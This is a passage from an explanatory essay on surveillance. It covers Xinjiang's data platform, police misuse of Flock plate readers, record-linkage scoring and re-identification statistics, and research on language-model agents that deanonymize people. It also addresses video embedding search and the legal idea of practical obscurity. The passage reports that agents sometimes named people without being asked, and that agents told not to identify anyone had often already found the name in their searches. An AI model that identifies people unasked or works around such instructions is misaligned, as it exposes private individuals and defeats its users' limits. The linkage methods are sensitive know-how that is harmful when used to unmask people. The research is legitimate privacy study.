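The authorities in Xinjiang, the region in northwestern China where most Uyghurs live, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine far more kinds of data. Most public knowledge of how it works comes from *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to send information to the platform and receive instructions from it. Cure53, a security firm in Berlin, then reverse-engineered the app.

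According to Human Rights Watch, the platform tracks people through their phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitors their use of electricity and gas stations. Officials use the app to add personal details, from blood type and height to religious practice and political affiliation. The platform flags people for behavior the authorities consider abnormal, such as using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than usual, or leaving their registered area without permission. The app then directs an official to investigate and enter the findings, which are added to that person's data.

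The phone case shows why the authorities need to connect records. Neither a phone's location nor a subscriber list alone shows both who is carrying the phone and where they are. An official who has both, along with identity checks at a checkpoint, can discover that the person carrying the phone is not its registered user. This requires only comparing two entries, not an advanced model. Much of the platform's power seems to come from the range of records the state can compel people to supply and from its ability to send officials to their homes.

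Like Flock's exposed files, the app's code showed only part of the system. It revealed what officials could enter and what kinds of tasks they received, including 36 categories of people for special attention, but not everything the central system computed.

In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked classified Chinese documents that it called the China Cables. One bulletin reported that in one week of June 2017 the platform had flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to "education and training," the government's name for its detention camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. In December 2020 Human Rights Watch described a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, and found that the platform had flagged the vast majority for lawful behavior. These figures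 show that the platform's output led to detention on a large scale, but not that it accurately identified people who had committed violence. The Chinese embassy in London dismissed the China Cables as fabrication, and the Chinese government presents its policies in Xinjiang as a response to terrorism and extremism.

These documents mostly concern 2017 and 2018, and outsiders know much less about how the platform operates today. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compare how governments and companies design and run it and five other systems, including Flock's plate readers, without treating them as equal in scale or harm. They acknowledge that studying covert systems from public sources leaves gaps. They find that some features recur in both democracies and autocracies, such as the use of administrative data for law enforcement and weak compliance by users,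 which undermines human oversight. They also find that accountability may fail because a centralized system under executive control faces no formal oversight, or because a fragmented system divides responsibility among so many agencies and companies that none clearly holds it.

### What search logs show about use and misuse

In the United States, a website called Have I Been Flocked collects audit logs of plate-reader searches through public-records requests to more than 6,500 agencies. Drivers can use the site to check whether police have searched for their plates. Its organizers warn that the logs are incomplete and often redacted.

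Some of the logged searches are based on behavior. Corvin (2026), in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches*, reported on 1,200 logs in which police used "loitering" labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. Standing around is usually legal, but the label alone doesn't show whether a search was improper, since an officer might have been responding to a report of someone trying car doors. The logs do show that police use the network to look at people who are lingering, which fits 404 Media's earlier finding that officers had searched Flock's cameras for people by description.

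The clearest evidence of misuse concerns officers who tracked people they knew. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* used police and court records to count at least 50 law-enforcement officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. Of these cases, 46 involved Flock's system. In 26, investigators or prosecutors said the targets were wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women the officers wanted to meet.

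Logs showed that a police chief in Georgia had looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m., while working 15 miles from her home. She had a mechanic's shop check her car for trackers three times and learned about the Flock plate readers only when he told her. He was charged with stalking and misusing the plate readers but died before trial. In Kansas, a police lieutenant described to his ex-wife the location of a day care center, which she had kept secret from him. He pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking. An internal investigation found that an officer in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, used the technology more than 40 times to track down a former domestic partner, Axios reports.

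These officers already knew whose car they were looking for, so they needed a network of cameras that stored every passing plate and let them search from a desk. They did not need a language model or a commercial identity database. The identity data in OS Investigate would matter more to an officer interested in a stranger, who could use it to get a driver's probable name and address from a car he had noticed.

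No one knows how common such misuse is. Flock says that the offenders are a small share of its 140,000 active users, and 46 cases would be about one user in 3,000. But that figure includes only cases that came to light, and many departments do little to check their officers' searches. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that Flock acknowledged 15 incidents of abuse and credited its accountability features with exposing them. The Post reached its higher figure two months later by searching police and court records, so the increase does not necessarily mean that misuse had grown.

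Having officers enter a reason for each search is weak protection against misuse, because they can lie. A Wisconsin officer labeled searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint. Prosecutors have charged him with misconduct in public office, and he has pleaded not guilty. An affidavit by another officer alleges that the charged officer was trying to find out whether she had visited an abortion clinic. Reviewers can't tell a false welfare check from a real one by the reason in the log, but they can more easily spot repeated searches for one plate in the middle of the night.

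Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told the Post that some misuse is inevitable and that the company's job is to help catch the people responsible. The logs have helped investigators catch them, though in the Georgia case the searches continued for about 13 months. In April 2026 Flock introduced an optional feature that scans for suspicious activity, such as repeated searches for the same vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. In August it announced automatic lockouts for unusual activity and said that by the end of the year officers would have to attach a case code to every search.

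These controls work for cases like that of an officer who looks up one woman's car 600 times, but they work less well for OS Investigate, where a single search with a valid case code could return the names and addresses of dozens of people who merely drove through the same neighborhood.

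## Linking records into identities and profiles

A search for the cars seen most often on one street returns license plates. To add the owners' names, arrests and relatives, the system has to determine which entries in other files concern the same people, which is called record linkage. This often works even when the files share no name or ID number, because a combination of a few ordinary facts usually fits only one person.

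### How few facts single a person out

Take a city of one million people. Knowing someone's sex leaves about 500,000 candidates, and knowing which of 100 equal districts they live in leaves 10,000. A full birth date leaves about 34, since a span of 80 years contains about 29,200 dates. None of these facts identifies anyone alone, but together they allow 2 × 29,200 × 100 = 5,840,000 combinations, almost six for every resident. The expected number of other people who share a given resident's combination is

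999,999 / 5,840,000 ≈ 0.17,

and the chance that nobody shares it is about 84%.

Real people aren't spread so evenly over ages and districts, so estimating the true share requires census data. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 census data to estimate that five-digit ZIP code, sex and birth date were likely to single out 87% of US residents. The figure fell to 53% when town replaced ZIP code, and to 18% when county did.

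Sweeney's famous 87% figure is probably too high. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) found 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle had too little detail about Sweeney's method to explain the gap, but suspected that it came from the 1990 ZIP code tables, which group ages into five-year bands. Their estimates are much closer at the county level, where Golle found 15%. With only the year of birth, rather than the full date, plus ZIP code and sex, the share of people who are unique drops from 63% to 0.2%.

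To identify someone from a unique combination of facts, a person also needs a second file that contains the same facts and a name. Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Hospital records without names often included the same birth dates, sexes and ZIP codes. According to Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?*, Sweeney used a voter list in this way to find the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

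In a later test, Sweeney's team tried to name volunteers who had put their DNA profiles online. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier 2013) reports that 579 volunteers had given all three facts and that the team named 241 of them, or 42%, almost all correctly. The team presumably missed many of the others because they weren't in the voter rolls or other public records it searched. Police have this problem less often, because a registration file lists the owner of every registered car.

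### Scoring a pair of records

Records contain typing errors, nicknames and old addresses, so a program that required exact agreement would miss many true matches. The statisticians Fellegi and Sunter solved much of this problem in 1969. *A Theory for Record Linkage* showed how to score a pair of records by how unlikely their agreements would be if the records belonged to different people.

The method uses two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the probability that the field agrees when both records concern the same person. It is below 1 because clerks make mistakes and people move or marry. The second, *u*, is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records concern different people. A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative, and a missing field adds nothing.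 Each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong to one person.

Suppose the registration file lists the red pickup's owner as Robert Hale, male, born on March 14, 1981, in district 40 of the imaginary city. An arrest record names an R. Hale with the same sex and birth date, but in district 72. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, suggests an *m* of 0.98 for birth date and a *u* of 0.005 for surname. The other values here are invented or follow from the city's numbers.

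| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.57 |
| Birth date | Agrees | 0.98 | 1/29,200 | +14.80 |
| Sex | Agrees | 0.99 | 0.5 | +0.99 |
| District | Disagrees | 0.80 | 0.01 | −2.31 |
| Total | | | | +21.05 |

A score of 21 doesn't settle the match, because the program had a million owners to choose from. If the arrested man is in the registration file once, a randomly chosen entry has a one-in-a-million chance of being his, which gives a starting weight of −19.93. Adding the score to this weight gives 1.12, so the odds that the two Hales are the same man are about 2.2 to 1, a probability of a little over two thirds.

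Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. The program links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. If a police force wanted to be 99% sure before linking or rejecting automatically, its thresholds in this example would be 26.6 and 13.3, and a clerk would have to review Hale's case. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any chosen rates of false links and missed links, this kind of rule leaves the fewest pairs for manual review. Arizona's immunization registry still works this way. *Probabilistic Rules/Logic*, part of the IWeb administrator guide, describes three results (match, non-match and unsure) and weights built from *m* and *u*.

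If the districts had matched, the probability would have risen to 99.9%. A surname held by only one person in 100,000 would have had almost the same effect. It would be worth 16.5 points by itself, and the program would link the records despite the different districts. People with unusual names are easier to link and to clear of suspicion.

Adding the weights is valid only if the fields agree or disagree independently of each other. Twins violate this assumption because they share a surname and a birth date, and often an address. The number of comparisons is also a problem. Two files of 100,000 records make ten billion pairs, so programs usually compare records only within blocks, such as people in the same district. This saves much computing, but a program that blocked by district would never have compared the two Hale records.

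### Movements as an identifier

A person's movements can single them out, much as a birth date and a district can. *Unique in the crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset, according to the summary in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026).

The percentage varies with the place and with how people use their phones. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of the frequent callers in Shenzhen, and that further points raised this only to about 80%. The risk persists in larger datasets. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* puts it at 22% or more, on its lowest estimate, when locations are accurate to about a kilometer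 and times to an hour.

A few license plate reads can also single out a vehicle. Gao, Sun and Cai (2019), in *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces*, studied a month of reads from 516 camera sites in Guangzhou, China. They sampled 100,000 vehicles, drew a few random reads from each one's record, and counted how many of the sampled vehicles had been at all the same cameras in the same periods. Five reads singled out about 90% of the vehicles, even when the researchers recorded only which half of the day each read fell in.

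That 90% figure doesn't apply directly to a police database. The full dataset held 14 million vehicles, 140 times as many as the sample, so some vehicles that were unique in the sample would match others in the full set. Gao and colleagues also found that consecutive reads identify a vehicle less well than scattered ones, because many cars follow the same road for a while. But police records keep the exact time, and times recorded to the second are enough to tell most vehicles apart.

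Phones and plates also differ in more basic ways. A phone goes into buildings and onto trains with its owner, while a plate reader records only a car, and only when it passes a camera. Police don't need a pattern of movements to identify a car whose plate they have already read, but unique movements can help when they don't start with a plate. For example, an analyst who knows the times and places of four burglaries could search for cars recorded near all four. Even if the search returns only one car, the burglar may have travelled another way, such as by bicycle.

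If a city replaces each license plate with a random code before sharing plate data with researchers, the record of each car's movements stays intact. Anyone who knows where a neighbor parked on five occasions could probably find that neighbor's movements for the whole month.

### What language models add

The Fellegi–Sunter method needs structured fields, but police and data brokers hold much of their information as prose. A witness might say that the driver of a pickup had a ladder rack, worked nights at a bakery and mentioned a daughter's swim meet. A language model can turn this account into fields and infer a missing one, such as the hours when the driver commutes. It can then propose candidates whose trucks pass the bakery late in the evening, and check each one against the remaining details, such as whether they have a daughter who swims.

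This research began with inferring personal details. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models could guess where people lived, what jobs they had and how much they earned from ordinary online comments. Later experiments have moved on to identifying people by name.

Lermen and colleagues first tested an agent, a language model that can search the web on its own. They took the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 of the users correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to name most of the others. Its recall, the share of people it named correctly, was 67%, and its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%.

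Each profile cost between $1 and $4 to process. Counting the failures, that is roughly $1.50 to $6 for every correct name.

In other tests, the researchers gave their program two sets of profiles to pair without searching the web. One language model summarized each person's posts, and another turned each summary into a list of numbers, which software compared to find the most similar profiles. More capable models then chose among the closest candidates and gave a confidence level for their choices. The table gives results from both kinds of test.

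| Test by Lermen and colleagues | People sought | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, on the open web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit, on the open web | 25 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers, on the open web | 36 | 25% | 90% |
| LinkedIn profiles, among 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Film fans in different Reddit communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

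On the LinkedIn test, an older algorithm that compared lists of employers, cities and skills found 0.1% of the people at the same precision. The similarity search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from a model reading the candidates and reasoning about them. The film fans were much harder to match because the program could use only their opinions of films, and nearly half had just one film in common between their two profiles. At 90% precision, the program found 3% of people with one shared film and 48% of those with ten or more.

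Recall falls only slowly as the number of candidate accounts grows. At 90% precision, it fell from 68% with 1,000 accounts to 55% with 89,000 on the LinkedIn test, and Lermen and colleagues roughly project 45% for a million. They acknowledge that these figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn page has not been careful about anonymity, and removing the link afterwards leaves the revealing things they wrote in place.

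How much a language model helps depends on how sparse and messy the data is, and a decades-old classical algorithm is enough for tidy data with plenty of overlap. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. An agent got a few of one person's ratings, with errors added, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous records. With eight ratings, the classical algorithm, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 all succeeded at least 97% of the time. With only two, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of cases, compared with 56% to 60% for the algorithm and 53% for Claude 4.5.

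The same researchers then gave an agent 40 search histories from logs that AOL released in 2006, chosen because the searches repeatedly concerned the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. In one case, the clues were a specialized profession, some local institutions and the kinds of places the person went, which each fitted many people but together fitted only one. Ko and colleagues also found that agents sometimes identify people without being asked. Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 invented cases framed as harmless analysis.

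The newest test, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), measures how much of this ability depends on the connection to outside data. A model wrote fictional interviews with 822 people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, using facts from their public web pages, with names removed. The five best of fifteen configurations identified 47% to 48% of the interviewees. Without web search, three of the models still identified 15% to 28%.

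This complicates the comparison of "model only" with "model and data", because a trained model already contains some data about people with a public presence. It should matter less for plate reads and police files, which a model can get only through a connection unless somebody trained it on them.

Wen and Li also found that the agents' main difficulty was getting the right person into the search results. Even the best configuration did so for only 53% of the interviews. Once the person appeared anywhere in the results, the agents identified them 91% of the time. A police system that starts with a complete list of local car owners would probably have less trouble with the search step, though nobody has tested this, and it would still need enough detail to choose among the owners.

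An agent that withholds a name may still have found it. When Wen and Li told the agents not to identify anyone, average accuracy on a sample of 143 interviews fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, its searches had already found it, and anyone with access to the search log could read it there.

### Whether a profile reveals more than its parts

Matching a few fields is enough to link two records, and the link connects all their other fields too. Once someone has matched a hospital record to a voter by birth date, sex and ZIP code, the diagnosis is attached to a name. In the AOL logs, a few searches about work and local places were enough to identify the person who made them, which also attached a name to that person's searches about illness, debt or a family crisis. Linking several files this way builds a profile of the person.

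Matthew Guariglia of EFF told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that AI can combine personal data into an "exceedingly intimate portrait" of someone's private life. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026) gives the example of a person who often visits a mosque's website, responds to its posts and carries a phone near the building during services. A model could infer that this person belongs to the mosque, even though no record lists them as a member. American lawyers call a related idea the "mosaic" theory.

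A whole profile reveals more than its parts, as a small example shows. Suppose a clinic releases 100 records without names, one of which shows HIV, and somebody also has a list of the 100 patients. Without a way to link the two files, each patient has a 1% chance of being the one with HIV. If both files contain birth dates and no two patients share one, matching the dates identifies the patient with HIV and rules out the other 99. Neither file contained this information, which came from knowing which rows belong to the same person.

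The mosque example works by probability instead. Suppose 2% of a city's drivers attend the mosque, and that parking nearby on a Friday is ten times as common among them as among other drivers, and regularly visiting its website is twenty times as common. Parking alone raises the probability that a driver attends from 2% to 17%, and the website alone raises it to 29%. Both together raise it to 80%, provided the clues are independent. They might not be, because someone who runs the café next door parks there every Friday and may also check the website for service times to know when customers will come. The combined records support a much stronger guess than either does alone, but the profile may present that guess as a fact.

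Linking records does not always reveal more than the records do separately. Two files that hold the same information reveal nothing more when joined. A single detailed source can also reveal intimate facts without any linking. Gao and colleagues point out that the two places a person visits most are very likely home and work. A month of that person's movements would show both places on its own. Checking which of a profile's conclusions needed more than one source shows what the linking added.

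### "It was already available"

Defenders of these systems can reply, much as Flock did about OS Investigate, that a profile contains nothing its user couldn't already look up. The research partly supports this. Lermen and colleagues say their models use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognize, and that the change is in the cost. A profile of Robert Hale requires no new observation of him. Twenty years ago, police investigating him for murder would have pulled the same records by hand.

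But they would not have done it for everyone who drove past the school. If an investigator needs three hours to put a name to one anonymous account, 10,000 accounts take 30,000 hours, or about fifteen years of full-time work. At $1 to $4 each, an agent could attempt all of them for $10,000 to $40,000. Even when information can be found about any one person, collecting it for a whole town may be impractical. Like Levinson-Waldman, Guariglia argues that the time and money this work required used to protect people. The experiments can't prove that historical claim, but they show that this protection is now much weaker for people who write online.

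Some facts are not available at all until someone matches the files, as with the clinic's HIV patient.

The objection is weakest for movements. Anyone standing on the corner on Tuesday evening could have watched the pickup go by, but by Thursday someone who hadn't been there could find out only because a camera had recorded the truck and somebody had kept the record.

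## Coverage, stored footage and the cost of search

A police force can gain a capability by adding cameras, keeping footage or paying less for each search, even if its plate-reading model never improves. For example, its ability to find out on Thursday where a red pickup was on Tuesday depends first on how many cameras the truck passed.

### How coverage adds up

Suppose a plate reader correctly reads a passing plate with probability *p*, so it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the truck passes *n* cameras and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

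1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A network of cameras can miss almost nobody even if each camera performs only moderately well in a test. With *p* = 0.7, one camera reads the truck's plate 70% of the time, at least one of two cameras reads it 91% of the time, and at least one of five reads it 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.3⁵). The chance that at least two of the five read it, which would also show which way the truck was heading, is 96.9%.

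Here *n* is the number of cameras the truck passes, not the number the police own. A driver who keeps to back streets may pass none, while a commuter who passes the same camera ten times in a week gives that camera ten chances to detect the car. According to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*, Flock scans twenty billion vehicles a month. The United States has nearly 300 million registered vehicles, so the average is about 70 scans per vehicle each month, though a car in a city with many cameras will be scanned far more often than one in the countryside.

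The formula does not hold when cameras fail for the same reason. If mud makes 30% of plates unreadable and every camera reads all the others, five cameras together still read only 70%, and adding more would not help. Testing a single camera would give 70% for both this network and the one that reads 99.8%.

Real networks probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of plates are unreadable to every camera, and each camera independently has a 7/9 chance of reading any other plate. One camera again reads 0.9 × 7/9 = 70% of plates. Five cameras together read 0.9 × (1 − (2/9)⁵), or about 90%, and adding more cameras can't raise the figure above 90%.

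Vendors' accuracy figures often leave out the failures that cameras are most likely to share. Intertraffic's *Automatic Number Plate Recognition* notes that most companies claim read rates in the high nineties, but only for plates that a camera can read, which excludes those behind a bike rack or under snow. Parking Today's *The Promise and Challenges of LPR* separates the capture rate, the share of passing vehicles whose plates a system captures, from the accuracy rate. If a camera captures 75% of plates and reads 93% of those correctly, *p* is about 0.7, but the vendor could truthfully advertise 93%.

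Some failures that affect many cameras at once are temporary. BGR's *4 Reasons Why Automatic License Plate Readers Make Mistakes* lists rain and fog among the causes of misreads, and a storm may affect every camera in town one day and none the next. BGR also describes toll cameras that failed to read Pennsylvania's new license plates. Buying more cameras with the same software would do little to fix this kind of failure, but one software update might fix it in every camera.

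Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* advises buyers to measure capture and accuracy at different speeds and with different plate types. To predict what a network can do, buyers would also need to check whether its cameras miss the same plates.

### Searching footage that nobody indexed

Police can search old footage in new ways as software improves, but only where a camera was recording at the time. Suppose that in 2023 a town's software recorded only the color and body type of each vehicle. An analyst that year could not have searched for a ladder rack, even if one was plainly visible. If the town kept the footage, a newer model can process it again and make ladder racks searchable.

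This works through embeddings, the strings of numbers that let software compare a picture with a typed description. A neural network called an encoder produces them, and developers train it so that a picture and a matching description get similar numbers. Ji, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STaG*, describe the usual training method. The encoder receives a batch of pictures with their captions, and for each picture *i* the training program calculates a penalty:

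−log [ exp(*vᵢ* · *tᵢ* / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*vᵢ* · *tⱼ* / τ) ].

Here *vᵢ* is the picture's embedding, *tᵢ* is its caption's embedding, and the sum covers every caption in the batch. All embeddings have length 1, so the product *v* · *t* is 1 when the two point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. The constant τ controls how strongly the penalty depends on small differences in similarity. Training reduces the penalty by moving each picture closer to its own caption than to the others, and a second penalty matches each caption to its picture in the same way.

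Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how the search works. Suppose "pickup with a ladder rack" becomes (0.8, 0.6), one frame becomes (0.6, 0.8) and another becomes (0.8, −0.6). The first frame scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.28, so the first ranks higher without anyone having to label the frames.

In *ForeSea*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) built a complete search system of this kind for surveillance video. A tracker finds the people in the footage and cuts it into short clips, each following one person. The encoder turns each clip into an embedding, which the system stores with the camera, time and position. A user can then type a question, or add a photograph and ask when "this person" entered a building. The same encoder turns the question into an embedding, the system retrieves the three closest clips, and a video-language model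 uses them to answer.

Park and colleagues tested the system on UCF-Crime, a collection of crime footage that other researchers released in 2018. The system answered 66.0% of multiple-choice questions correctly but was much worse at locating the relevant moment in a video. They scored this by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true time ranges by the total time the two ranges covered. If an event lasts a minute and the system's answer starts and ends thirty seconds late, the score is 33%. The average was 13.6%, so an analyst would often have to watch the surrounding footage. The videos averaged about six minutes, whereas a city's archive may hold months of footage from each camera.

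### Upgrading cameras that are already installed

When the analysis runs on a central server, replacing one model changes what the operator can search for on every connected camera, with no work on the cameras themselves. The operator still has to run the new encoder over any old footage it wants to search, because embeddings from two different encoders aren't generally comparable.

A newer model doesn't always help much. When Park and colleagues tried four encoders on the same footage, overall accuracy stayed between 64.8% and 66.0%. Replacing the model that answers the questions had a larger effect in an earlier search system, where one swap raised accuracy from 62.9% to 68.1%. Connecting the index of people to an unchanged video model raised its accuracy on photograph-based search questions from 49.5% to 60.5%.

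Another approach is to have a model describe footage in words and then search the text. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for body-camera footage. The team, which includes staff of the Rochester, New York, police, built it for training and review. The system processes the picture and sound of each 30-second stretch together and stores the result in a text-searchable database. It runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a department could use it without sending its footage to an outside company.

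A text index can find only what the descriptions mention. In Park and colleagues' test, a model given only machine-written captions answered 52.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for one given human-written captions. The second figure is an upper limit, since the researchers wrote the questions from those same captions, but the gap suggests that the machine-written captions left out much of the information needed to answer them.

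No upgrade can restore details that the camera never recorded. In *Video Surveillance Metadata Extraction with Multimodal LLM Agents through Iterative Dialogue Exploration*, Domingos (2025) found that video resolution changed accuracy at classifying incidents by up to 12 percentage points. IPVM's *The Impact of Generative AI On Video Surveillance (2025)* (2024) judged that generative AI had improved search but done little for basic detection of people and vehicles. An old camera with a new model may therefore miss the same people as before, but the operator can ask many more questions about the people it did record.

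### Finding people on unfamiliar footage

Researchers usually test person search on collections of pictures cropped from camera footage to show one person each. The software ranks the pictures by how well they match a description or another photograph. It does much better when it has been trained on pictures from the same collection as the test rather than from elsewhere. The table shows two recent comparisons.

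| Task and measure | Trained on the same collection | Trained on a different one |
|---|---|---|
| Written description: right person ranked first | 75.9% | 38.3% |
| Written description: right person in the first ten pictures | 94.1% | 68.3% |
| Matching across cameras: right person ranked first | 91.2% | 51.5% |
| Matching across cameras: mean average precision | 79.0% | 24.6% |

The first two rows come from *Generative Retrieval for Unsupervised Text-Based Person Search* (2026) and concern a 2024 method called RDE, which searched 3,074 pictures of 1,000 people. The other two rows come from *DiffReID*, in which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their own method for recognizing the same person on different cameras.

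Mean average precision measures how well a system ranks all the pictures of a person near the top, not just one of them. It is therefore more relevant to following someone around a city, and it falls much further on unfamiliar footage. On such footage, a system might find an analyst one good picture of a suspect but would probably miss much of the suspect's route.

The gap is shrinking. *Generative Retrieval* also tested a model trained on 1.2 million other pictures with machine-written descriptions. Without further training on the test collections, it ranked the right person first in 47.5% to 62.7% of searches, depending on the collection. Ji and colleagues adapted existing models to a new collection using its unlabeled pictures, which any camera operator has plenty of. This raised the success rate of one strong model from 48.7% to 57.4%, well below the 76.5% it reached with human-written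 descriptions from the new collection. One training run took about 25 minutes on four graphics processors.

Poor images lower the results further. One of Ji and colleagues' adapted models ranked the right person first in 44% of searches with the original pictures, but in 36% with severe blur added. Severe darkness had about the same effect. Every search in these tests had a correct match to find, but the person police are looking for may never have passed a camera. As a city's archive grows, it also includes more people who resemble the suspect.

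### The cost of following someone

In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Jones*, in which police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, but for different reasons. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) tried to turn five justices' reasoning into a test by calculating what the same tracking would have cost by other means.

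| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Two agents in one car following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from a phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Almost all the savings come from needing fewer agents. Bankston and Soltani put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. The car team needs five agents around the clock, while the GPS device takes four agent-hours to install and remove and has a $40 monthly fee. Their estimates exclude the price of equipment and the time agents spend reviewing the locations afterwards.

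The cost of analyzing video has fallen similarly. *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025) put it at roughly 10 cents per hour of footage with Google's Gemini. Ji and colleagues' figures imply a 2026 price of 44 cents per hour of footage, at one frame per second. The vision-language model they used took 0.11 seconds to describe each picture, on four processors that together cost $4 an hour, so the 3,600 frames in an hour of video would take 396 seconds to process.

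A city with 1,000 cameras records 24,000 hours of video a day. The table compares the two machine prices with the cost of human watchers, assuming each person watches ten screens and earns the same $50 an hour.

| Method | Per hour of video | 1,000 cameras for a day | For a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human watchers, ten screens each | $5.00 | $120,000 | $43.8 million |
| Ji and colleagues' compute price (2026) | $0.44 | $10,560 | $3.9 million |
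| Stanley's estimate (2025) | $0.10 | $2,400 | $876,000 |

The machine prices are rough and cover only computing. Ji and colleagues' pictures each showed a single pedestrian, and describing a street with twenty people would cost more. An operator could also spend much less by skipping frames in which nothing moves.

Analyzing the whole city to find a single suspect would cost $295,680 over 28 days at 44 cents an hour, more than the five-car team, and would still miss the suspect wherever there was no camera. But the cost doesn't grow with the number of people the police want to find, and in a city of one million it comes to about 30 cents per resident. Once the index exists, another search adds almost nothing to the cost. Ji and colleagues' system answered a query in under six milliseconds.

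The police could also analyze only the footage they need. For the red pickup, analyzing three hours of footage from ten cameras near the school would cost about $13.

### Practical obscurity

Lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection information has when it is hard to find. The Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989 about criminal records scattered among courthouses and police stations, which anyone could inspect but few would gather. In *Jones*, Justice Samuel Alito made the same point about people's movements that Levinson-Waldman makes about stakeouts and tails, writing that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

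Bankston and Soltani build on the work of Harry Surden, a law professor who argues that high costs can act as an unwritten right. When technology removes the cost, lawmakers can replace it with a legal one. Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb for when courts should step in: a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. Under this rule, the beeper is acceptable because it is only about 2.6 times cheaper than the car team, but GPS is a violation because it is nearly 300 times cheaper than the beeper.

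They admit that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, and the result can also depend on what a court compares. They wrote only about location tracking, but applying their test to the city's cameras shows the problem. At 44 cents an hour, machine analysis is about 11 times cheaper than paying people to watch ten screens each, so it would fail the test. If each person watched twenty screens, it would be less than six times cheaper and would pass. A technique could also become 27 times cheaper through three successive threefold cuts in cost, and each cut would pass if the court compared the new cost only with the previous one.

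Police can reply that they were always allowed to do this, and that software only makes it faster. An officer may follow a car on a public road, or ask a school for its recording and watch it. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *United States v. Knotts* (1983), where police had used a beeper to follow a container of chloroform to a cabin. The Court declined to treat police efficiency as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome greater efficiency, but not a radical increase in police power without new legal limits.

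The police have a good argument for searching for the pickup near the school. A detective could have watched the same thirty hours of footage, and in a kidnapping probably would have. Expensive searches also made kidnappers harder to catch, so cheaper searches have benefits that comparing prices leaves out.

As with linked records, the reply is weaker when nobody would have made the search at the old price. It also doesn't cover searches into the past. A surveillance team can follow a suspect only from the day the police choose one. With stored footage, the police can trace someone's movements through the weeks before they had any reason to, which in 1983 would have required following everyone.

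A warrant requirement is one way to replace the practical limit on searches with a legal one. If officers had to spend a few hours per person making the case to a judge, a murder investigation would barely slow down, but they couldn't look up everyone who drove past the school.

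## Errors and missing capabilities in the connected system

When a search costs almost nothing, police can run it on everyone who passes a camera. Even a very low error rate then produces many false alerts, and testing the camera or the model separately isn't enough to predict how many.

### False alerts from a long watchlist

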